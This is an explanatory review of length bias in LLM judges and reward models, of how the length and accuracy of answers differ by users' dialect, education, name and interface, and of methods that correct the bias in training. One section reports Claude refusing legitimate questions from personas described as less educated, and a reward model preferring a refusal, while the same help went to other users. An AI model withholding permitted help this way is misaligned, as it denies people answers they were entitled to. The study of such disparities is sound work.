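When rating overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%, but the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people if it was at least twice as long. The difference between judges and people was also larger for how natural an answer sounded (6.5 points) than for its relevance (1.4 points).

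The difference also varied by language. It was between 7.5 and 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, and close to zero in Hindi and Yoruba after Mikhailov and colleagues excluded three unreliable judges. They warn against attributing this to language alone, because the English answers came from older models and covered more kinds of task. Only one person judged each pair before a reviewer checked the work, so the study can't show how much people would have disagreed.

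Length seems to matter less for questions about computer code. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.18 between answer length and the gap between LLM judges' scores and people's scores, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in that gap. The judges were stricter than people on short, medium and long answers alike.

### Reward models that mark down verbose answers

Evidence about LLM judges may not apply to reward models, which learn their preferences from different data. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models. The oldest, released by OpenAssistant in 2023, uses a small language model called DeBERTa. Three come from the company Skywork, which trained them the same way but started from different language models. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

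The test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3.1 8B tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution "in a much more verbose way". Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect solution and either the original correct solution or its verbose rewrite. If length had no influence, the reward model would choose correctly equally often in both cases.

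The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution, followed by its correlations between length and score. The pooled correlations come from RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
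| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The old reward model scored much better on mathematics when the correct solution was verbose, because it chose the longer solution for its length. When the two solutions were of similar length, it did no better than chance.

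The four newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The Ai2 model's accuracy fell by 25 points, almost to the level of guessing. The researchers conclude that selecting training data to avoid a preference for wordy answers can overcorrect.

A reward model can reasonably mark down a padded solution, since a reader might also prefer a concise one, but it is a mistake to mark it down so heavily that a wrong solution wins. A small language model wrote the verbose versions and could have introduced errors that a good reward model should penalise, which may explain some of the drop.

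These results refute the claim that reward models always favour length, but they don't show that the newer ones always favour brevity. All four have positive pooled correlations, and the three Skywork models slightly favour longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The Ai2 model has a pooled correlation of 0.369, but also the largest drop on verbose solutions and a slightly negative within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval.

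One possible explanation is that a reward model can favour extra length up to a point and penalise it beyond that. The correlations describe ordinary variation between answers, while the rewritten solutions were far longer than a school mathematics problem needs. A developer who assumed that every reward model favours length, and so penalised long answers, could make the Ai2 model even more likely to prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

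### Subtracting length from the reward model

The researchers also tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models, using a method that works in either direction. Before a reward model gives an answer a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gave a direction, $p$, which represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lies along this direction:

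$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If a list had only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$, and verbosity corresponded to the first, $p = (1, 0)$, the new list would be $(0, 2)$. For the many reward models that calculate the score as a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$, the method changes the score by $-(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Verbose answers lose points relative to concise ones if the reward model favours verbosity ($w \cdot p$ is positive) and gain points if it penalises verbosity ($w \cdot p$ is negative), so nobody has to decide the direction of the correction in advance.

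The method cut the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions from 34.2 points to 0.8 in the DeBERTa model, from 25.0 to 6.4 in the Ai2 model, and from 13.9 to 3.1 in Skywork's larger Qwen model. It made little difference in Skywork's Llama model, where the gap fell from 7.5 points to 5.5. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias in isolation tends to redirect the problem instead of removing it.

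The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. Correcting the models raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The correction barely changed the newer models' picks, probably because length had little influence on them when solutions varied naturally.

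The method is harder to justify for open-ended questions. For AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated a new direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. These answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction may include thoroughness along with verbosity. Using the corrected scores to pick answers raised the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it for the Ai2 model.

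On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. Even correlations this weak can have a large effect after training. Suppose a reward model's scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of one point, and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. With a correlation of 0.10, each extra token then adds 0.002 points, the same slope as in the first worked example, where answers grew from 200 tokens to 300. With a correlation of 0.04, they would still grow by 40 tokens.

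## Which users get answers that are too long, too short or too thin?

A reward model's preference for length might lengthen some users' answers more than others'. Most researchers who compare the answers different users get have measured accuracy, some have counted words, and very few have measured thoroughness. We can't reliably infer one of these from another, because an answer can become less accurate while staying the same length, or lose half its words and still include everything useful.

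### Dialect

The most detailed comparison concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammatical rules, which allow "she fun" for "she is fun", for example. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven language models the same multiple-choice questions in standard American English and in African American English. There were 2,850 exam questions from 57 subjects and 1,333 logic problems, which a language model rewrote in African American English using 11 grammatical rules. Each model had to explain its reasoning in standard English, in fewer than 400 words, and then choose an answer.

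The table shows the results for questions in standard English first and African American English second. A higher reading-ease score means simpler text.

| Model | Average length of explanation | Reading ease | Accuracy in social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 352.0 / 352.5 | 40.5 / 48.5 | 85.3% / 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 171.6 / 170.2 | 46.4 / 51.4 | 70.8% / 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 359.0 / 362.8 | 46.9 / 58.0 | 67.1% / 54.8% |
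| Llama 3.2 3B | 247.2 / 250.0 | 43.8 / 52.4 | 61.3% / 50.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 260.1 / 262.2 | 45.2 / 50.1 | 74.6% / 64.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 162.6 / 167.9 | 51.6 / 62.8 | 76.6% / 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 231.0 / 229.3 | 38.7 / 43.3 | 57.5% / 51.1% |

The explanations hardly differed in length. Those from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were only 1% and 3% longer for the questions in African American English. The researchers mark these differences as statistically significant, but they may be due to chance, because the reported test statistics, 1.21 and 1.56, are too small to be significant on the usual test. The 400-word limit could have hidden a difference in GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, whose explanations were often close to it, but probably not in Gemma 2 or GPT-3.5.

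The explanations did become simpler. The reading-ease score comes from a formula devised by Rudolf Flesch in 1948:

$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

GPT-4 raised the score by eight points. A writer could do the same by shortening every sentence by eight words or by using about one fewer syllable in every ten or eleven words. The formula doesn't measure content, so a higher score doesn't mean an explanation leaves anything out. Zhou and colleagues did not measure thoroughness.

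Accuracy was lower for African American English in all seven models, and significantly lower in six. The average drop was about 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 on the logic problems. Rewriting the questions may have caused some of the drop by changing their meaning. For example, a question asking which statement about a remote procedure call "is true" became one asking which would "hold weight". When the researchers had GPT-4 translate 100 questions back into standard English, reviewers judged that 93.7% had kept their meaning, though GPT-4 may have corrected some of the changes as it translated.

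Artificial dialect can also make a gap look too small. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites an experiment in which questions rewritten by people lowered models' performance considerably more than those rewritten by rules.

### How reward models score dialect

A gap in a finished chatbot could have arisen at any stage of training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models directly. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English. Every reward model was less accurate on the converted items. The average drop was four percentage points, the largest was seven, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant.

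In one prompt, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. When both answers were in standard English, one reward model correctly gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet, but when both were in African American English, it gave the higher score to a refusal to help. A policy trained on such scores could learn to give some people much thinner answers.

However, chatbots mostly reply in standard English, whatever dialect the user writes in. Because the accuracy test converted both the prompt and the answers, it doesn't show how well a reward model judges standard English answers to someone who writes in African American English.

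Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. This pushes chatbots towards standard English, but not towards shorter or simpler answers.

The preference was also much less consistent on text written by people. In 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their translations, six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant preference. This is a weak test because the tweets had no prompts and are little like chatbot answers. But the result raises the possibility that the reward models were partly giving lower scores to unnatural writing. In an earlier evaluation of some of the conversion rules, speakers of the dialect rated the converted text about 3 out of 5 for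 naturalness.

Length may have contributed too. Some of the rules remove words such as "is", which can make a converted answer slightly shorter. A reward model that favours length would score it lower for that reason alone. Mire and colleagues did not measure length, so their results can't rule this out.

### Education and fluency in English

The best-known evidence on education comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara's *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, putting a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. The gaps were smaller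 on the science questions, and GPT-4's slight drop for less educated users was not significant.

The researchers measured accuracy and refusals, not length, but a refusal is an extreme case of a thin answer. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it described the question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so in those cases it was withholding information it had. But people rarely introduce themselves this way, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies may have exaggerated the effect.

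Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested part of this on two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They compared users who stated that they were Black, Singaporean or White with users who revealed a background only through dialect. Stating an identity led to more refusals and, for Black users, to answers less similar to a reference text from Wikipedia. With dialect alone, refusals almost disappeared and answers moved slightly closer to the reference, but they were also more negative on topics such as politics and religion.

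This result may not contradict the finding that African American English lowers accuracy, because the two experiments changed different things. Haq and Saldías put only the instruction into dialect and left the text that the model had to respond to in standard English, while Zhou and colleagues rewrote the question itself. Haq and Saldías also asked for a single sentence, so they could not test length, and they did not vary education.

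Other evidence on education is mixed. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the styles of invented people and found that education and native language were strongly related to performance on two reading comprehension tests. But in *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested predictions of harmful drug reactions, ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 did worse for highly educated users. These experiments also measured performance rather than length, so they don't show that less educated people get shorter answers, or even that they always get less accurate ones.

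*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the largest recent study of fluency, comes closer to measuring thoroughness. The researchers took real requests typed in Chinese and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They rated each request from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then had 34 open-weight models each answer 5,000 requests, and an LLM judge rated the answers.

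When one aspect of a request was one point better, the answer was 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Moving that aspect from its lowest level to its highest would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

The answers tended to match the request in content, organisation and vocabulary, but they did not pick up users' spelling mistakes. The content rating covers relevance and how fully a text develops its ideas, so requests with less developed ideas tended to get less developed answers.

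Such answers are thinner, but the model may not be the cause. The researchers told the translator to make low-content requests vague and short on detail, so the model had less information to use. All the tasks also involved writing, such as editing a user's text, where answers naturally resemble requests to some extent. Among pairs of requests with similar meanings, the more fluent one still generally got a better answer, although better grammar had the opposite effect. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.55.

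### Names, gender and ethnicity

ChatGPT can also store a user's name between conversations, and had access to it in about 15% of chats in 2024. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether names affect answers. They gave GPT-4o mini the first messages of real conversations several times, changing only the stored name. GPT-4o then compared the answers without being told which name went with each.

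The table covers the sample of 100,000 prompts on all subjects. A figure of 50% would mean no difference between the groups, and ties count as half.

| Comparison | Feature | Share of pairs in which the first group's answer had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's names | Simpler language | 52.1% |
| | More concise | 51.3% |
| | More specific examples | 48.7% |
| | Additional aspects or context | 48.6% |
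| Asian and White names | Longer | 50.7% |
| Hispanic and White names | Longer | 50.6% |

These differences are statistically significant but tiny. If the shorter answer always counted as more concise, and the lengths of answers to a prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, an average difference of about two tokens would make answers to women more concise 51.3% of the time. Answers for Black and White names did not differ significantly in style.

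Some tasks showed slightly larger gaps. When users asked for information about a company, those with men's names got the longer answer 51.9% of the time. But GPT-4o's evaluations showed no significant differences between the groups in overall quality, including completeness and conciseness.

Even the small differences are uncertain, because GPT-4o is an unreliable judge of style. Its ratings for simple language had a correlation of 0.48 with people's, and it agreed with them on which answer was simpler only 58% of the time. Counting words would measure length more reliably. The experiment also can't detect effects of how people write or what they ask, since every name came with the same message.

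### Voice and text

The largest differences in length come from the interface. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four assistants the same account of a fight, in which the speaker mentioned being injured but not how badly. They gave it to each assistant 30 times by text and 30 times by voice, and recorded how often the reply told the user to get medical care.

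| Assistant | Median words, text | Median words, voice | Told to get care, text | Told to get care, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Gemini's text and voice answers differed in both length and content. A shorter spoken reply makes sense, because a listener can't skim. At 150 words a minute, Gemini's typical text answer would take 2 minutes 40 seconds to hear and its typical voice answer about 18 seconds. But voice users were also less likely to get the most important advice, and people may choose voice because an injury, for example, makes typing hard.

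When GPT left out the advice by voice, its reply was usually very short. Its spoken replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, with a median of 26 for those without the advice and 140 for those with it. This weakens Lee and colleagues' argument that length alone doesn't explain the missing advice, which rests on GPT leaving it out more often by voice even though its spoken and written replies had similar median lengths.

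Gemini's results support their argument better. When the researchers sent the recordings through Google's developer interface, Gemini's replies were just as short, with a median of 45 words, but all 30 told the user to get care. These replies show that a short answer has room for the advice, though they came from a different version of the model.

All these results come from one scenario, and assistants may behave differently when someone asks for a recipe or help with homework.

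### Other languages, older people and accessibility

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models answered legal questions in Spanish, with average lengths ranging from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. Their answers tended to be longer than those written by experts, most noticeably on easy questions. A flawed reward model would explain this pattern better than uncertainty would. But the paper doesn't compare Spanish with English, so it can't show that Spanish speakers get longer answers than other people.

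Models that wrote more also tended to be more correct, with a rank correlation of 0.78, so the longer answers were not simply padded. Among individual answers, the correlation between length and correctness was much weaker, at 0.21.

The clearest problem for languages with less training data is accuracy. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models make more errors in Swahili and Burmese, and that some do well on questions about American culture but much worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. Reward models' length bias could also differ between languages, as it did in the LLM judges that Mikhailov's team tested. Training would then lengthen answers more in some languages than in others.

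The evidence on age is indirect. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* discusses 14 invented people in connection with poor performance, of whom four are elderly and nine did not finish high school. The paper tested how well models handled writing styles attributed to these people. It didn't survey older people about whether the answers were too long or measure how well anyone could read them. Education is also only a rough guide to literacy.

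Eloundou and colleagues tested users who said they had a visual impairment. They found small differences in harmful stereotypes on most tasks, with exceptions including career advice and prompts for creative work. They did not measure length, and the model had information only about the impairment, not about how the person would read the answer. Someone using a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, may have to listen to an answer written to be read on a page. A 400-word answer could be a greater burden for that person than for someone who can skim it, although practised users often listen at high speed.

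### Who supplies the ratings

If raters and users want different lengths, even a reward model that accurately predicts raters' preferences will train the AI to write answers of the wrong length for users. Mire and colleagues point out that little is known about who the raters are, apart from partial documentation for public datasets and some developers' reports.

The sources of the datasets vary. According to the available descriptions, the first HelpSteer dataset drew on a small pool of American raters and the third on a large international pool. The Stack Exchange visitors whose votes make up the Stack dataset probably know more than average about the subjects they vote on. Some datasets have no raters. In part of RewardBench, for example, a stronger model's answer is assumed to be better than a weaker model's.

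We can't tell from raters' countries which dialects they speak, how much education they have or how they read. Mire and colleagues found that African American English was rare in the text used to train reward models. That could make a reward model worse at judging the dialect even if some raters speak it.

Raters' backgrounds could affect the level of detail they want. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of disagreements between raters and found that the complexity of the answers contributed to 10% of them in each dataset. They describe these as cases where the answers assumed different levels of expertise. One prompt came from someone who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. A physicist and a newcomer could reasonably choose different answers.

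More representative raters would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose 15% of users choose a long answer over a short one 30% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 60% of the time. If none of that 15% are raters, the long answer gets a reward of $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or 0.41. If raters match users exactly, the long answer still wins 55.5% of comparisons, and its reward falls only to 0.22.

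With a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a starting model that writes each answer half the time, the policy writes the long answer more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and 98.8% in the second. Adding the missing raters makes the reward more accurate, but it barely changes what users get, because a policy trained on a single score still can't give the minority a different answer.

### Is the reward model responsible?

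None of these experiments shows that a difference between users comes from a reward model's preference for length. Mire and colleagues show that reward models can treat dialects differently, but they did not train a policy to see how this affects answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters with less expertise may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and that training may then teach models to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

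Some gaps probably begin in pretraining. According to research that Haq and Saldías cite, African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets. A model trained on little text in a dialect may misunderstand questions written in it, regardless of later training.

However, recognising a dialect doesn't remove every difference. De Timmerman and colleagues tested three chatbot configurations on 100 excerpts from real conversations. When it reasoned before answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified features of African American English best but used the dialect least when continuing the conversations. The researchers call for changes to pretraining data and to the data used to align models with people's preferences, but their results don't show which matters more.

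The gap between voice and text seems to come from product design. Voice and text versions of an assistant can have different instructions or processing systems, even if they share a model. GPT's spoken replies are as long as its written ones, which Lee and colleagues think may be because OpenAI's system processes speech without first converting it to text. In some voice conversations, the assistants also asked whether the user was safe, but they never did so through the developer interfaces. A reward model could still have influenced each version, but a general preference for length would not by itself make Gemini's text answers nine times as long as its spoken ones.

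Models also adapt to the user. Zhou, Wan and colleagues narrowed the gap between dialects without retraining GPT-4, by telling it to act as an experienced teacher, recognise different dialects and explain things equally clearly in all of them. This cut the gap in accuracy from 10.7 points to 4.8 and the gap in reading ease from 8.0 to 2.5, so GPT-4 could evidently have answered many of the questions better than it did. But the results don't show how a model learns to adapt. It could pick up the habit from ordinary text, example answers or a reward model.

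The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 with an "uncensored" version that lacked its safeguards. On questions in African American English, the uncensored version wrote even simpler explanations, with a reading-ease score of 63.6, compared with 57.3 for the original. They conclude that safeguards may limit the tendency to simplify. If so, at least some of the later training reduces the gap. But the comparison did not include standard English, so the uncensored version might write more plainly for everyone.

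The clearest before-and-after evidence also suggests that later training can make answers more equal. Eloundou and colleagues compared four OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning. On the tasks they tested, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. They did not compare length or detail in this way, and these could have changed differently.

A similar experiment on length would need the same model at several stages of training, along with requests for the same information written by people from different groups. Let $b_A$ be the slope of the reward with length for group A's requests, and $s_A$ the standard deviation of the starting model's answer lengths. With the same notation for group B, the simplified calculation used earlier gives

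$$\text{gap after training} = \text{gap before} + \frac{b_A s_A^2 - b_B s_B^2}{\beta}$$

The gap can grow even if the slope is the same for both groups, as in the earlier example where answers varied more in length for one group than for the other. The reward model's preference for length would still be the cause.

Researchers would therefore need to do more than check whether the gap grows. They could give a reward model identical answers to both groups' requests, which would show whether it values length differently for each group. They could also train a second copy of the policy on a reward with the preference for length removed. Several results are possible:

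- If the gap exists before preference training and stays the same size, its source is pretraining or instruction tuning.
- If it grows under the ordinary reward but not under the corrected one, the reward model's preference for length is responsible.
- If it grows equally under both, some other part of preference training is responsible.
- If it appears in an app but not when researchers query the same model directly, the cause is product design.

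Besides counting tokens, researchers would need to list the points that a good answer to each request should contain, so that they could tell whether a shorter answer had lost padding or useful information.

### When a simpler or shorter answer is better

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) finds that language models' replies to mathematics students were substantially longer and harder to read than those of expert human tutors. If the experts are right about what students need, learners are getting answers that are too long. But shorter isn't always better, since inexperienced human tutors wrote much less than the experts.

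The simpler explanations for African American English could also be an improvement. Text with a reading-ease score of 48 is still fairly difficult, and many readers of any dialect might prefer it to text that scores 40. Zhou, Wan and colleagues narrowed the gap mainly by making the explanations for African American English harder to read, which lowered their score from 48.5 to 42.3. Narrowing the gap this way may not have helped anyone. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of harm, because a simpler explanation doesn't help readers if the answer is wrong.

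Simplifying an answer because of how someone writes is also different from simplifying it on request. An expert may use African American English or make mistakes in a second language, so neither is a reliable sign that the person needs less detail. Speakers may not welcome chatbots imitating their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably the more the chatbots used features of the dialect.

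Models can adjust their answers to a stated level of education. *ELI-Why* (2025) finds that explanations written for different levels differ systematically in length, complexity and word choice. But the paper notes that these measurements can't show whether readers understand more. To find that out, researchers have to test readers, ideally with varying literacy and knowledge of the subject.

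## How length bias is taken out of training

Researchers have tried to remove length bias from the comparisons used to train the reward model, the reward model itself, and the training of the policy. Most methods make answers shorter. The methods differ in what they treat as bias, and therefore in how much useful detail they might remove along with the padding.

### Rewriting the comparisons

In ordinary preference data, a longer answer usually differs from the shorter one in content too. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until long and short answers won equally often, but this doesn't separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, instead created new pairs in which only length or only content differs.

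They began with about 699,000 comparisons from seven sources, selected those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and took a random sample of 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then edited the answers in two ways:

- To change the length but keep the content, it added or removed filler, repeated sentences and wordy phrases until an answer was about as long as its rival.
- To change the content but keep the length, it removed, added or replaced details.

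The researchers then looked for pairs in which length had decided the outcome. When the reward model preferred a long answer, A, to a short one, B, they replaced A with a version cut to B's length, or B with a version stretched to A's length, and checked whether the preference flipped. If more than half of the edited versions flipped it, they counted the original preference as length bias. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. This figure measures bias in the reward model they used for scoring, not in the people who supplied the data, because the researchers had set the original labels aside.

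For each biased pair, the new training data contains a pair in which B wins against the shortened A. It also contains a pair in which the original A wins against a version of the same length with worse content. The full set has about 412,000 pairs.

Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. It agreed with these people 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9% before retraining, but random guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, where chance is also 50%, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, while accuracy on chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Retraining evidently weakened the preference for length, but these figures provide little evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise better content.

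The results look better for the policies trained on these reward models. Training with the retrained reward model produced answers 45% shorter than training with the original. Their ordinary win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. However, the starting model's answers were nearly twice as long as these shorter answers, and a reward with no preference about length should have left the length about the same. The retrained reward model therefore probably favoured short answers from this policy, and some of the improvement may come from reducing a small model's rambling.

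### Giving length its own score

Another approach leaves the comparisons unchanged and uses a separate part of the reward model to capture the effect of length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together, a main one with seven billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They combined the two as a "product of experts", which multiplies the models' preference probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this means adding their scores.

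Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead in the main model's scores and $b$ its lead in the small model's scores. Training raises $m$ with a strength of

$$1 - \sigma(m + b)$$

Suppose $m$ starts at zero and the small model gives the longer answer a lead of 2. If the longer answer is preferred, $b$ is 2 and the strength is only 0.12, because length already predicts the choice. If the shorter answer is preferred, $b$ is −2 and the strength is 0.88. The main model learns about seven times as much from the choice that length doesn't predict. After training, the developers discard the small model and use the main one to train the policy.

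The formula doesn't force the small model to learn about length, so Shen and colleagues relied on its size, a faster learning rate, and random noise that blurred the meaning of its input without changing the number of words. This only partly worked. In one setup, answers still grew by 14% under the new reward model, compared with 34% under an ordinary one. Human judges preferred the new policy's answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though the researchers note that they used a limited number of samples.

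Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the separation explicit by using the token count in training. Their reward model has one language model and two output layers, which produce a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$. If $L$ is the number of tokens, $\rho$ is a correlation within a batch of training examples, and $w_q$ and $w_\ell$ are the weights of the two output layers, training minimises

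$$-\log\sigma(\Delta q + \Delta \ell) \;+\; |\rho(q, L)| - \rho(\ell, L) \;+\; |w_q \cdot w_\ell|$$

The first term makes the sum of the two scores predict raters' choices, where $\Delta$ is how much higher the preferred answer scores. The other terms separate length from quality, as in Bu and colleagues' adaptive reward model, which keeps the length score. Chen and colleagues discard that score and train the policy on $q$ alone.

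Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons of answers written by people. The correlation between its quality score and length was only −0.03, and it agreed with raters 69.2% of the time, slightly less than the 70.1% for a standard reward model. It agreed with them 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one, up from 39.3% for the standard model. Longer answers may really have been better in ways the reward model could detect. Some length bias may also have survived, because training uses a correlation pooled across prompts, which can be low even if the model scores longer answers to the same prompt higher.

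Eight college students compared answers from policies trained on this reward model with answers from policies trained on a standard one with a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies for average length, so neither set could gain an advantage just by writing more. The students preferred the policies trained on this reward model at all three lengths tested, and by a wider margin for longer answers. They were instructed to value brevity and directness, so other users might judge the same answers differently.

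### Subtracting a line or a curve

The simplest correction needs no new reward model. Developers subtract a fixed amount for each unit of length:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. Several teams use 0.001 per character. In the first worked example, a reward of 0.002 per token lengthened the average answer from 200 tokens to 300. If a token has four characters, a penalty of 0.001 per character subtracts 0.004 per token. The net reward for each extra token becomes −0.002, and the average falls to 100 tokens. A reward model with larger scores would need a larger penalty.

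Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, let the scores themselves determine the correction. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate $b$, researchers fit a smooth curve through the average score at each length, using many scored answers. The method, locally weighted regression, fits a short straight line around each length, gives nearby answers the most weight and reduces the influence of outliers. Subtracting the curve from the scores leaves an estimate of $r^*$. Correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

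The following example compares the two corrections on four answers of different lengths to the same prompt. The reward model scores the longest answer highest. The linear penalty is 0.002 per token. The curve gives this reward model's average score at each length across many prompts, and it rises steeply at first before levelling off.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
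| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Original reward | 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| Linear penalty | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reward after penalty | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average reward at this length | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Reward after subtracting the curve | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The original order is D, C, B, A. The linear penalty changes it to B, C, D, A, moving D, the longest answer, from first to third. Subtracting the curve instead gives D, B, A, C. D stays first because it scores well even for a long answer, while C drops to last because it scores only slightly above average for its length. A overtakes C because the curve is steep for short answers, so being short had put A at a large disadvantage. The linear penalty corrects too little among the short answers and too much among the long ones.

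These differences grow in training. Suppose the starting model writes each answer a quarter of the time, for an average length of 188 tokens, and $\beta$ is again 0.05. The best policy under the original reward averages 399 tokens. With the linear penalty, the best policy writes B 87% of the time and averages 116 tokens. With the curve, it writes D 83% of the time and averages 349 tokens. Training can therefore still favour a long answer with an unusually high score, even after the curve removes the general advantage of length.

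The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.001 per token, D would have stayed first, and at 0.005 it would have come last.

Huang and colleagues tested both corrections on 33 reward models. Before correction, the average size of the rank correlation between length and score was 0.29. A penalty of 0.001 per character reduced this only to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models prefer short answers. The curve reduced it to 0.02. Using the penalty and the curve together raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. When the researchers used scores corrected by the curve alone to choose training pairs for DPO, the length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than with uncorrected scores.

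The curve method assumes that longer answers in the data are no better on average. If the 400-token answers in the example really were 0.3 points better than the 100-token ones, the curve would include that difference, and subtracting it would penalise the longer answers for being better. The curve also describes all prompts together, so it may not fit the answers to a particular prompt.

### Learning the curve during training

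A correlation between reward and length can miss a curved relation, so Zhao and colleagues built a method that learns the shape of the bias as the reward model trains.

In one method, researchers first train a standard reward model and allow it to become biased. Next, they train a small neural network to predict the reward model's scores from an answer's length alone, which gives a curve of reward against length. In the last stage, the reward model continues to learn from raters' choices but is also trained to reduce the correlation between its scores and the curve. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve can follow the reward model as its bias changes.

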